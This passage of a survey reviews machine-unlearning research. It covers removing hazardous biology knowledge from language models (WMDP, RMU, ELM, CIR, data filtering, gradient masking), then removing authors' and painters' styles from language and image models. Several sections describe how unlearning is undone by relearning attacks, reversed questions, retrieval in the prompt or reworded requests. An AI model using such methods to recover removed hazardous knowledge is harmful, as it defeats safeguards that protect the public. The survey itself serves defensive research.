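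In their Harry Potter experiment, this removal resisted attempts to extract the content, as well as a relearning attack that undid gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps. In a separate experiment with six million Wikipedia articles, switching off one article removed the facts found only in it and kept those that also appeared in other articles, much as retraining without it would. By the same logic, a fact about Hogwarts that also appears in many reviews would survive the removal of the novels. As with SISA, though, the developer must sort the sources before training.

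Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their method would work as well on non-fiction. The Harry Potter books are full of strange names that mark the target and are easy to replace, whereas a textbook has fewer of them and may consist largely of ideas and cultural perspectives. In a country-house memoir, for example, a housemaid who says "Beg pardon, ma'am" and steps back against the wall is following her period's rule about who steps aside for whom. Every word is ordinary English, so there are no distinctive terms to replace using a dictionary.

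## Removing expert knowledge of dangerous biology

A virology textbook has many distinctive terms, but most of them also appear in harmless biology. People who develop vaccines need to know how viruses enter cells and copy themselves, and so would someone who wanted to start an epidemic. A model developer who removes the dangerous knowledge has to decide how much useful knowledge to give up with it.

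### A public test of dangerous knowledge

It would be irresponsible to publish a list of the most dangerous facts in biology to test whether a model has forgotten them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses substitute questions, which cover knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of something dangerous. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and experts removed any they considered sensitive.

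The questions the experts removed included 122 on biology, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. A model's accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

The multiple-choice format is a weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A competent model that had never studied dangerous biology could use such hints to score well above 25%. A score very close to 25% after unlearning may therefore be a sign of damage, as a score of zero was for the Harry Potter questions in MUSE.

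### Pushing activations in a random direction

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method with the test, called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). Gradient ascent and NPO work on a model's output probabilities, but RMU works on the hidden states in one of its earlier layers. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the hidden state for token $t$ in the model being trained, and $h_0(t)$ the hidden state for the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The forgetting term is

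$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right],$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text. The vector $u$ has length one and points in a direction chosen at random before training, and the number $c$ makes it longer. Minimising this term moves the hidden state of every token in a forget text towards the same large, meaningless vector, so the later layers have little to work with. The retaining term holds the hidden states for other texts where they were:

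$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

The full loss is $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha$ between 350 and 1,600 depending on the model. Training changes only the MLPs in three neighbouring layers. For biology, the forget set was research papers the question writers had used, and the retain set was ordinary Wikipedia text.

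The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after Li and colleagues applied RMU to remove knowledge of both dangerous biology and computer security. The last three columns are for MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Dangerous biology | Virology | College biology | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
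| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

College biology scores fell by at most five points, but two of the three models lost all measurable knowledge of virology. The virology questions are introductory, and a developer would want a model to keep answering them. This damage barely shows in the average over all subjects because virology is only one of 57.

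The retain set is partly responsible, since general Wikipedia text gives little indication of where dangerous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. Li and colleagues had also collected papers on harmless biology to help mark this boundary. But they found that RMU worked better without them, and chose a retain set with quite different content so that the model would not relearn what it had unlearned. This is a practical example of entanglement, because the texts that could protect the model's knowledge of ordinary virology also help to restore its knowledge of the dangerous kind. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

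*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and related methods for disturbing all features of a hidden state alike, including those shared with harmless subjects. It proposes a more selective disturbance.

### Training an expert to write like a novice

An early version of RMU pushed hidden states in a direction associated with novices. Li and colleagues dropped the idea when they found that only the size of the push mattered, not its direction. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) returned to the idea of a novice but applied it to the model's output instead of its hidden states. Their method, ELM (erasure of language memory), relies on the model's own ability to recognise expert writing.

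Suppose a forget text comes after an introduction such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons", and then after one that attributes it to a novice. If the text is much more probable after the first introduction, Bayes' rule implies that the model associates it with expertise. ELM makes this comparison for every token. With $c_-$ for the expert introduction, $c_+$ for the novice one and $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, the new target probabilities are

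$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}.$$

All the probabilities on the right come from the original model, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.3 without an introduction, 0.4 after the expert introduction and 0.1 after the novice one. With $\eta = 1$, its new probability is $0.3 \times 0.1/0.4 = 0.075$, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. A word like "the" is about equally likely after either introduction, so its probability hardly changes. ELM therefore avoids the damage that gradient ascent on a novel does by making ordinary words less likely too.

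The model then learns to match these targets on the forget set and its own original predictions on the retain set. For smaller models, Gandikota and colleagues added a third term, which trains the model on fluent continuations generated from the target probabilities. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small matrices added to the early layers.

ELM reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to between 29.7% and 33.7% on the five models in the main comparison. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, biology accuracy fell from 71.3% to 32.2%, while the MMLU average fell from 63.7% to 61.6%. On the same model, RMU left biology accuracy at 46.2% and reduced MMLU to 56.5%, so its good results on Zephyr didn't carry over to a newer model.

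Gandikota and colleagues also wanted models to write sensibly when asked about the forgotten subject, which RMU often prevents. They measured this by how poorly a second language model predicted the replies, so lower scores are better. On Zephyr, the original model scored 6.0, ELM 10.9 and RMU 24.8, but on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU scored 3.0 and ELM 7.4. The measure is flawed because a reply that repeats one phrase over and over also gets a low score.

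It's less clear that ELM removes anything. A developer can compute the target probabilities by putting different introductions in front of a text, so the original model can already write like a novice while retaining all its expert knowledge. Thaker and colleagues got a similar effect for Harry Potter by instructing a model to feign ignorance. ELM makes the novice behaviour permanent, but no term in its loss requires removing the expertise from the weights.

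### How much comes back after retraining

RMU withstood two early tests, neither of which changed the model's weights. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the hidden states of the unlearned models, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks got answers from the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, reversed questions could still retrieve all 25 Challenger facts after unlearning with RMU.

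However, when Li and colleagues trained a model further on computer-security texts after RMU, its score on the security questions recovered. They considered this acceptable for a company that keeps its weights private, because the company can apply unlearning as the last step before deployment. It is a serious failing for a model that anyone can download.

Deeb and Roger found the same with facts that the retraining did not teach. Their figure of at least 88% came from tests on three sets of pretraining knowledge, one of which was a version of WMDP without duplicate questions. Unlearning more aggressively didn't solve the problem. In a test on the dates of historical events, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, but accuracy on the dates was still high after retraining.

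The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover. After RMU, the recovery rate was high even for the birthdays.

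The 88% applies only to facts, not to all of an expert's ability. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test skills because learning part of a skill helps with the rest, as learning part of a social context does. Working out why an experiment failed is such a skill, and it may matter more to a would-be attacker than any single fact.

One way around this problem is to compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using small models of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They measured how much biology text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on all the articles. A model that had learned biology and then unlearned it with RMU needed only 13 million tokens, far fewer than the 85 million needed by a model trained without the biology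 articles.

### Unlearning only what is specific to a fact

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, propose an explanation for these failures. Suppose a model is trained to unlearn "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the link between France and Paris, but also by weakening the model's general knowledge of capitals, or of how to continue a sentence after "is". They estimate that unlearning this sentence in a small Llama model disrupts "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Retraining on other facts would then repair the general knowledge, which would make "Paris" likely again.

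Their method removes the general part before it changes any weights. For each token, the usual change to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors: the activation $a$ that enters the matrix, and the gradient $g$, which gives the direction in which the output should move. CIR first takes out of $a$ whatever it has in common with other texts:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a' \cdot p_i)\,p_i.$$

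Here $\hat m$ is the average activation, scaled to length one, and $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the directions along which activations vary most across the forget set. CIR treats $g$ the same way, then builds the change to the matrix from $g_{\text{pure}}$ and $a_{\text{pure}}$. Sondej and Yang used 24 such directions for activations and 36 for gradients. ROME's matrix $C^{-1}$ shrinks an edit along directions that many subjects use, while CIR removes those directions from the edit entirely.

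The choice of loss also mattered. Training the model to give the right answer a low score stopped it from producing the answer, but it could still pick the answer in a multiple-choice question. Changing the output of the middle-layer MLPs so that it no longer overlapped with the original output worked better.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 of WMDP's biology questions, and stopped as soon as the loss on general text had risen by 0.1%. Two older methods had almost no effect within that limit, so they allowed those methods a 3% rise. They then applied the relearning test that Deeb and Roger designed. On the held-out facts, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the better of the older methods. This ratio makes CIR's advantage sound more impressive than it is, because it comes from dividing by a very small number. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the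 older method must have lowered it by 1.25 points at most. The comparison still shows that CIR had a lasting effect, while the older methods had almost none.

In 50 further runs, retraining undid only the unlearning that happened after the loss on general material had risen by 0.1%. If this holds more widely, it helps to explain the high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger found, since they allowed accuracy on retained material to fall by up to 5%. But Sondej and Yang arrived at the 0.1% limit by trial and error, and other models may need a different one.

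Unlearning 112 facts, at less than three seconds of processor time each, is also a much smaller task than unlearning a science. Sondej and Yang expect that biological safety would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and point out that existing collections of dangerous texts consist mostly of harmless sentences. More work is needed because unlearning a fact in one language only partly removes it in others. Unlearning the French capital in English affected the German version of the sentence 54% as strongly as the English one, the Russian version 16% and the Portuguese version only 4%.

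A more basic difficulty is that CIR protects whatever the forget texts have in common. That is sensible for a list of separate facts, but a developer removing a field of expertise may want to remove some of what the texts share, such as familiarity with laboratory methods.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A developer who has yet to train a model can try to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models are close to something that most unlearning research lacks, a retrained reference model for real pretraining knowledge. The filter has two stages:

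1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subjects that WMDP covers. A simple search lets through any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 92% of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, examines the rest and rejects those it rates as dangerous.

The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more of the terms, which removes 8.42% of the main training data. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter has 44% precision when it catches 98% of the dangerous documents, so more than half of what it discards is harmless. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology.

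Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, so filtering adds little computation to a training run that is already planned. A developer who already has a finished model would have to train a new one from scratch to use this method.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts activations on dangerous texts. This would make sense if models that lack the knowledge can still use hints in the list of answers, but models with disrupted activations can't use them.

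Filtering was much harder to undo than unlearning. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject, more than ten times as much as methods applied after training could resist. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues warn that 10,000 steps isn't a lot for a determined attacker, although good training text on the subject may be hard to get.

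They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about dangerous biology. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit hints in the questions.

### Confining the subject to removable weights

Filters miss some dangerous documents, and the model learns from them. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that tolerates such mistakes. The developer trains on everything but controls which weights each document can change. Documents on the target subject change only a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

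Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve some attention and MLP units in every layer and sort the training data into three groups.

- For documents that clearly belong to the target subject, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- For documents that clearly don't belong to it, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
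- For all other documents, training proceeds as usual and can change any weight.

The third group will contain some target documents that nobody has recognised. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, they contribute much of the prediction for any biology article, labelled or not, so most of the change from training on it goes to them. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly each kind of document changed each part of the network. In experiments that removed Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging for larger models, though all the models in these experiments were very small.

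In the Wikipedia experiment, the target was all of biology. At any given level of general ability, the masked model was worse at biology than a model trained without biology articles, and also worse than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. It took about 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach a given level of general ability. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as with the stricter filter and seven times as many as after RMU.

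The developer has to choose the subject before training, as with SISA and with the separate neurons that Ghosal and colleagues assign to each source. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to avoid this by moving the knowledge within a model that has already been trained. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, or experts. Further training on dangerous texts changes only the router and a set of target experts. Further training on general texts, with the target experts switched off, changes only the original experts, whose dangerous knowledge should decay from lack of use. The developer can then remove the target experts. However, the attention layers and the parts that all tokens share stay frozen, so any dangerous knowledge encoded there will remain.

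### Teaching a new model from an unlearned one

A developer who already has a model could also use distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). After unlearning, the teacher's weights may still encode the dangerous knowledge, but the student starts from fresh weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs. Knowledge that never appears in those outputs can't reach the student, so distillation could remove knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed.

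The argument depends on which texts are used to train the student. An unlearned model may produce gibberish about the target subject, or its probabilities for unlikely words may still carry traces of the removed knowledge, so it's safer to leave texts on that subject out of the student's training. O'Brien and colleagues describe a proof of concept by Lee and colleagues (2025, not the MUSE team) that combined distillation with filtered data. The students had up to 500 million weights and resisted up to 500 steps of retraining. This agrees with the results for filtering, but the attack was only a twentieth as long as the one in the filtering tests.

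Distillation takes more compute than RMU or ELM because the student must be trained separately and the teacher has to process the same text. But the developer can reuse the work that went into the teacher and doesn't have to know which of the original training documents gave the teacher its knowledge of the subject.

### When the information is in the prompt

A model that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool could supply such text automatically, and Xu and colleagues point out that stored memories and document indexes can bring back information that a developer has removed from the weights.

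O'Brien and colleagues think the added danger is limited when the material is easy to find, since a person could use the same search tool directly. A company that keeps its weights private might even benefit, because it could give vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and let everyone else use the same model without it.

Circuit breaking did better on this test because it interferes with the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

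Filtering also seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on abilities that depend on precise information. A model can't work out a fact about a virus if it hasn't seen the few documents that contain it, but it can be rude without having learned any particular fact. Sondej and Yang expect a similar problem with CIR, because it doesn't change representations that are common across many texts, and the representations behind a general tendency are likely to be common.

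## Removing an author's style from a language model

An author's style is a set of habits rather than a piece of information. An author may prefer long sentences or plain words, or keep the narrator close to one character's thoughts. Other writers share many of these habits.

A language model can copy Jane Austen's words by reciting the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. It can also copy her style without repeating any of her phrases, for example by describing a delayed train with her irony and balanced clauses. Most unlearning methods for books target only the author's words.

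### What copyright law protects

Copyright protects an author's expression but not an author's style, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) explain in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. American law also excludes ideas, methods and concepts, and courts set these aside before they compare two works. What remains of a novel usually gets broad protection, according to Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. Expression covers more than exact wording, so even a thoroughly reworded version can infringe if it reproduces distinctive characters, relationships or narrative structure. A new story in a living novelist's style may therefore be lawful, while a retelling of her plot in quite different prose may not be.

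Style can still matter indirectly, because American developers defend copying books for training as fair use, which depends partly on the effect on the market for those books. The US Copyright Office has said that output in a similar style could harm that market, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* accepted a version of this argument, although Meta won the case. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a model on one author's works to imitate them should not count as fair use. One remedy they suggest is a safeguard that stops a general-purpose model from imitating individual authors except in parody. This safeguard would be a form of suppression, and they acknowledge that users can get around such safeguards by rewording a request.

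EU law protects "the author's own intellectual creation". In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) interpret this to include stylistic choices and narrative voice as well as plot and character. They also note that EU law does not protect ideas or stock elements, and has exceptions for parody and pastiche.

### Imitating a style without the words

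Chakrabarty and colleagues showed how well a model can learn an author's style without repeating the text. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, training it to turn a description of a scene into the author's passage. They then had the models write scenes held out of the training data. Readers from leading American writing programmes compared the results with imitations by trained writers, without knowing which was which. The readers had an estimated 74% chance of judging the model's version closer to the author's style.

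The models' excerpts shared few words with the originals, scoring between 0.16 and 0.23 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts have in common in the same order. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which reports a similar experiment, calls this kind of learning "style extraction".

A method that looks only for shared wording would miss such imitations. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SUV*, developed one for 500 well-known books, most of them under copyright. They deliberately left everything but recitation alone, on the grounds that existing infringement cases mostly concern verbatim excerpts and that removing more would damage the model. Their method has three steps:

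1. It gives Llama-3.1-8B short stretches of each book and picks out those that the model continues almost word for word.
2. It asks the model for another continuation of each stretch, in a different genre.
3. It trains the model to prefer the new continuation to the real one, using the preference method from which NPO derives.

To limit the damage, SUV compares the gradient of the unlearning loss, $g_p$, with the gradient of the loss on unrelated text, $g_u$. If the two conflict, so that $g_u \cdot g_p < 0$, it removes the conflicting part:

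$$\tilde g_p = g_p - \frac{g_u \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_u\rVert^2}\,g_u.$$

It also penalises large changes to weights that matter more for unrelated text than for the recited passages.

The number of passages with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 fell from 1,264 to 23, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 65.4% to 64.6%. At least one passage still scored 0.86, so the model still recited some text. The evaluation didn't measure style, and the excerpts that impressed expert readers in the other study would all have scored below 0.5.

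SUV also leaves much of the content in the model. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, which introduce the Dursley family, the original model recited the next lines. The unlearned model wrote that the Dursleys were boring people, apart from the money they had made from the "wizarding world". The prompt hadn't mentioned magic, so the model still connected the family with wizards.

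### Scoring style separately from wording

Scharrenberg and Sun wanted to know whether unlearning removes an author's style as well as the words. They chose works from before 1900 by eleven Dutch authors, about three from each, and had language models translate passages into modern Dutch and English. This gave them about 500 passages, each paired with a request for a similar scene. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, separately in each language.

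About 130 of the passages formed the forget set, and the remaining 350 or so formed the retain set. The forget set included every book by some authors and only certain books by others. Scharrenberg and Sun applied NPO to the fine-tuned models, with a penalty for changes on the retain set.

To score the results, they built PSALM, which uses another language model, GPT-5-nano, to compare a model's answer with the original passage on writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and world-building. For each of these, GPT-5-nano first answers six narrower questions, which for writing style cover vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical devices, organisation and tone. It then weighs its answers and gives a score of 0 (clearly different), 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0 (nearly identical). Four further scores estimate whether a legal defence such as parody or pastiche might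 apply.

The table shows average scores on the forget set. The wording scores combine exact matches with two measures of overlap, and the ranges in the last column cover both languages.

| Compared feature | Untouched model, English / Dutch | Fine-tuned model, English / Dutch | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.25–0.35 |
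| Characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.15–0.35 |

Exact copying fell to zero. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that NPO greatly reduces stylistic similarity but leaves a detectable trace, and that memorising a style is separate from memorising words. Their results support the first part of this conclusion better than the rest.

### How much of the style was left

The fine-tuned models' high style scores don't show that the models had learned anything beyond the words of the passages. The models mostly recited the passages, and a copied passage has the same style as the original. Even the Dutch model, which copied less, reproduced the whole passage in 90% of its answers on the forget set.

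After unlearning, the English style scores were only 0.07 to 0.17 above those of the untouched model, a small difference on a scale whose lowest two steps are 0 and 0.3. The choice of passages can make nearly as much difference, since the untouched English model scored 0.18 for style on the forget set and 0.30 on the retain set, though it was fine-tuned on neither. The Dutch scores remained further above those of the untouched model, by 0.17 to 0.27.

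Scharrenberg and Sun note that NPO reduced the scores for wording more than those for content, by about 0.16 in English and 0.21 in Dutch. But the two English scores had different baselines, since any two stories are likely to share more in their characters and plots than in their exact wording. If the English model had returned to its untouched state, its wording score would have fallen by 0.95 and its content score by 0.78, a difference of 0.17. The English result is therefore close to what complete removal would have produced. In Dutch, complete removal would have reduced both scores almost equally, so the difference of 0.21 suggests that something remained.

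After unlearning, the model may have kept a general ability to write Dutch fiction rather than any particular author's style. Llama's original training was mostly in English, and fine-tuning on hundreds of Dutch literary passages could have improved that ability. Most of those passages were in the retain set, so the model was supposed to keep the improvement.

The prompts may also account for some of the remaining similarity. According to the paper's description, the untouched models received requests based on abstract themes, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models received the questions used in training, which named characters, settings or events from the passage. An appendix, however, describes comparisons on identical prompts. If the prompts did differ, the unlearned models had more help than the untouched ones in matching the originals. That might explain why the answers that still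 scored as very similar after unlearning did so mainly on characters and world-building.

Scharrenberg and Sun also cite a statistical test of whether the unlearned models had returned to their untouched state, which would require average scores within 0.1 of the untouched model's. They report that none of the scores for wording, style or content passed. But the table printed as evidence compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and only on the retain set, where a developer would want the two to stay close. The appendix gives the "baseline" score for English plot structure as 0.98, which is the fine-tuned model's score. The test needs a comparison between the unlearned and untouched models on the forget set, which is missing. Even with that comparison, failing the test wouldn't prove a difference, because it can also mean that there was too little data to establish similarity.

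The unlearned model should be compared with a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, rather than with the untouched model. If only some of an author's books were in the forget set, this reference model would still learn the author's style from the others, so the unlearned model should keep it too. The published averages combine these authors with those whose books were all in the forget set. The reference model was not trained, though it would have taken little compute, since all the experiments together took only about 30 GPU-hours.

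### Works the model was supposed to keep

On the retain set, average scores for style and voice fell from nearly 1.0 to about 0.83–0.86. The drop in style was statistically significant in English but not in Dutch. Some of the decline in both scores may be over-forgetting, but much of it could come from the model reciting passages less often. The share of answers that copied the whole passage fell to 55% in English and 45% in Dutch.

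If every exact copy scored 1.0 for writing style, the other English answers must have averaged about 0.60 to produce the overall mean of 0.82. That is twice the untouched model's 0.30 for style and voice together. But the same rough calculation gives those answers an average of 0.49 on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, so many of them probably still contained stretches of copied text. The retain set therefore doesn't show how well the model could write in an author's style without copying the author's words.

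### What the judge measured

Scharrenberg and Sun checked the judge on 50 pairs of texts that they had written or selected to represent each level of similarity. Its score was within 0.2 of the intended one in 237 of 250 trials, which shows that it applied their instructions consistently. No lawyers or literary scholars checked whether those instructions match what a court or a reader would recognise as an author's style. The researchers call this check the most pressing next step.

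The same language models translated nearly all of the passages, which probably gave the eleven authors some habits in common. The judge also compared each answer with only one passage, not with an author's work as a whole. An answer could therefore score 0.3 because it resembled that author, nineteenth-century fiction in general or the translator's English. Comparing the same answers with passages by the other ten authors would help separate these explanations.

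The largest gap in the design is that Scharrenberg and Sun tested the models with questions that had also been used to train them. NPO might have taught a model to avoid one passage in response to one question, while leaving it able to imitate the same author in a new scene. The low overlap after NPO doesn't settle this, because the models in the GPT-4o experiment imitated their authors very well with a similar ROUGE-L score of about 0.2. Low overlap is compatible with either a lost style or an excellent imitation. Scharrenberg and Sun didn't ask for new scenes or try a relearning test, so it is unclear whether NPO removed the style or only suppressed it on familiar questions.

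### Styles learned in pretraining

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether unlearning can erase an author's style that a model learned in pretraining. PSALM offers little evidence on this, because its models learned the passages from ten passes of fine-tuning, which changed only small matrices added to the model. Discarding those matrices would have removed everything the fine-tuning had taught, but a style learned along with the rest of English can't be removed that way.

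It is unclear how much of an individual author's style a model absorbs this way. Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning. Although the prompts contained 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style, expert readers clearly preferred the human imitations to the models'. The models may have learned too little about these authors in pretraining, or later training as polite assistants may have suppressed what they had learned. In the second case, fine-tuning on an author's books would have worked partly like a relearning test.

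Research on how models represent style suggests that an author's style would be difficult to remove. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a model rewrite samples of an author's prose, changing one aspect at a time, such as tone, syntax or structure. For each aspect, they subtracted the rewritten text's hidden states from the original's to get a direction pointing towards the author's style. The directions for different aspects shared a large component. After they removed it, what remained of each direction averaged 63% of its original length, and 60% of pairs now pointed in partly opposite directions.

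When Tran and colleagues added the shared component to a model's hidden states, its writing moved towards the author's style, and adding the remaining parts moved it further. An unlearning method that deleted a single "style direction" would therefore probably leave much of the style in place. Deleting the aspects of style one by one may also change aspects that were not targeted. When asked to change only the vocabulary, the rewriting model changed vocabulary more than anything else in 98.5% of cases, but when asked to change only the structure, it changed structure most in only 25.5%. Changing how a passage is organised tends to change its tone and sentences too. Tran and colleagues warn that the shared component may partly reflect the model that did the rewriting. They were also steering a model towards a style, and nobody has shown that the same directions would remove one.

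A developer would also have to choose a forget set, the training data whose influence is to be removed. The author's books are the obvious choice, but a model can also learn a famous style from quotations, parodies and imitators. A model retrained without any of Ernest Hemingway's writing could still learn his short declarative sentences from the many writers who copied them. That model would fully achieve the aim of undoing training on his books, but it might still imitate him well.

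## Removing a painter's style from an image generator

Researchers have worked far more on removing styles that image generators learned in pretraining than on removing authors' styles from language models. One reason is that anyone can get a picture in an artist's style by adding the artist's name to a prompt. In 2023, several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with openly released weights. The usual test case is Vincent van Gogh, whose thick, swirling brushstrokes are easy to recognise.

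### How noise becomes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. To train one, a program adds random noise to a captioned picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts some of the noise that the network predicts, often in about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The prompt influences each step through cross-attention layers, which pass information from the words to each part of the picture.

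To make the picture follow the prompt closely, the program gets two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference. If $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$ and $c$ is the prompt, the program uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is greater than one. If $c$ is "Van Gogh", the bracket holds what his name contributes to the picture at that step.

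### Steering away from the name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reversed the sign of this contribution. Their method, ESD (erased stable diffusion), is a forerunner of ELM, the method that trains a language model to write like a novice. It aims for a new model in which a picture becomes less likely the more the original model associates it with Van Gogh:

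$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly. But Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with a ratio of picture probabilities with and without the prompt, and a diffusion model's noise predictions indicate how the logarithms of those probabilities change. This gives a target that the new model can learn:

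$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big].$$

Suppose the original model predicts noise of 0.5 for one number in the compressed picture without a prompt, and 0.8 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With $\eta = 1$, the new target for "Van Gogh" is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$. His name now moves the picture away from his style, as strongly as it used to move it closer. The method needs only his name and none of his paintings, because the model generates the half-finished pictures used for training.

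Which pictures are affected depends on which weights the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers and removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining layers and also removes aspects of his style from pictures in many other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-x for removing an artist's style because it interferes less with other styles.

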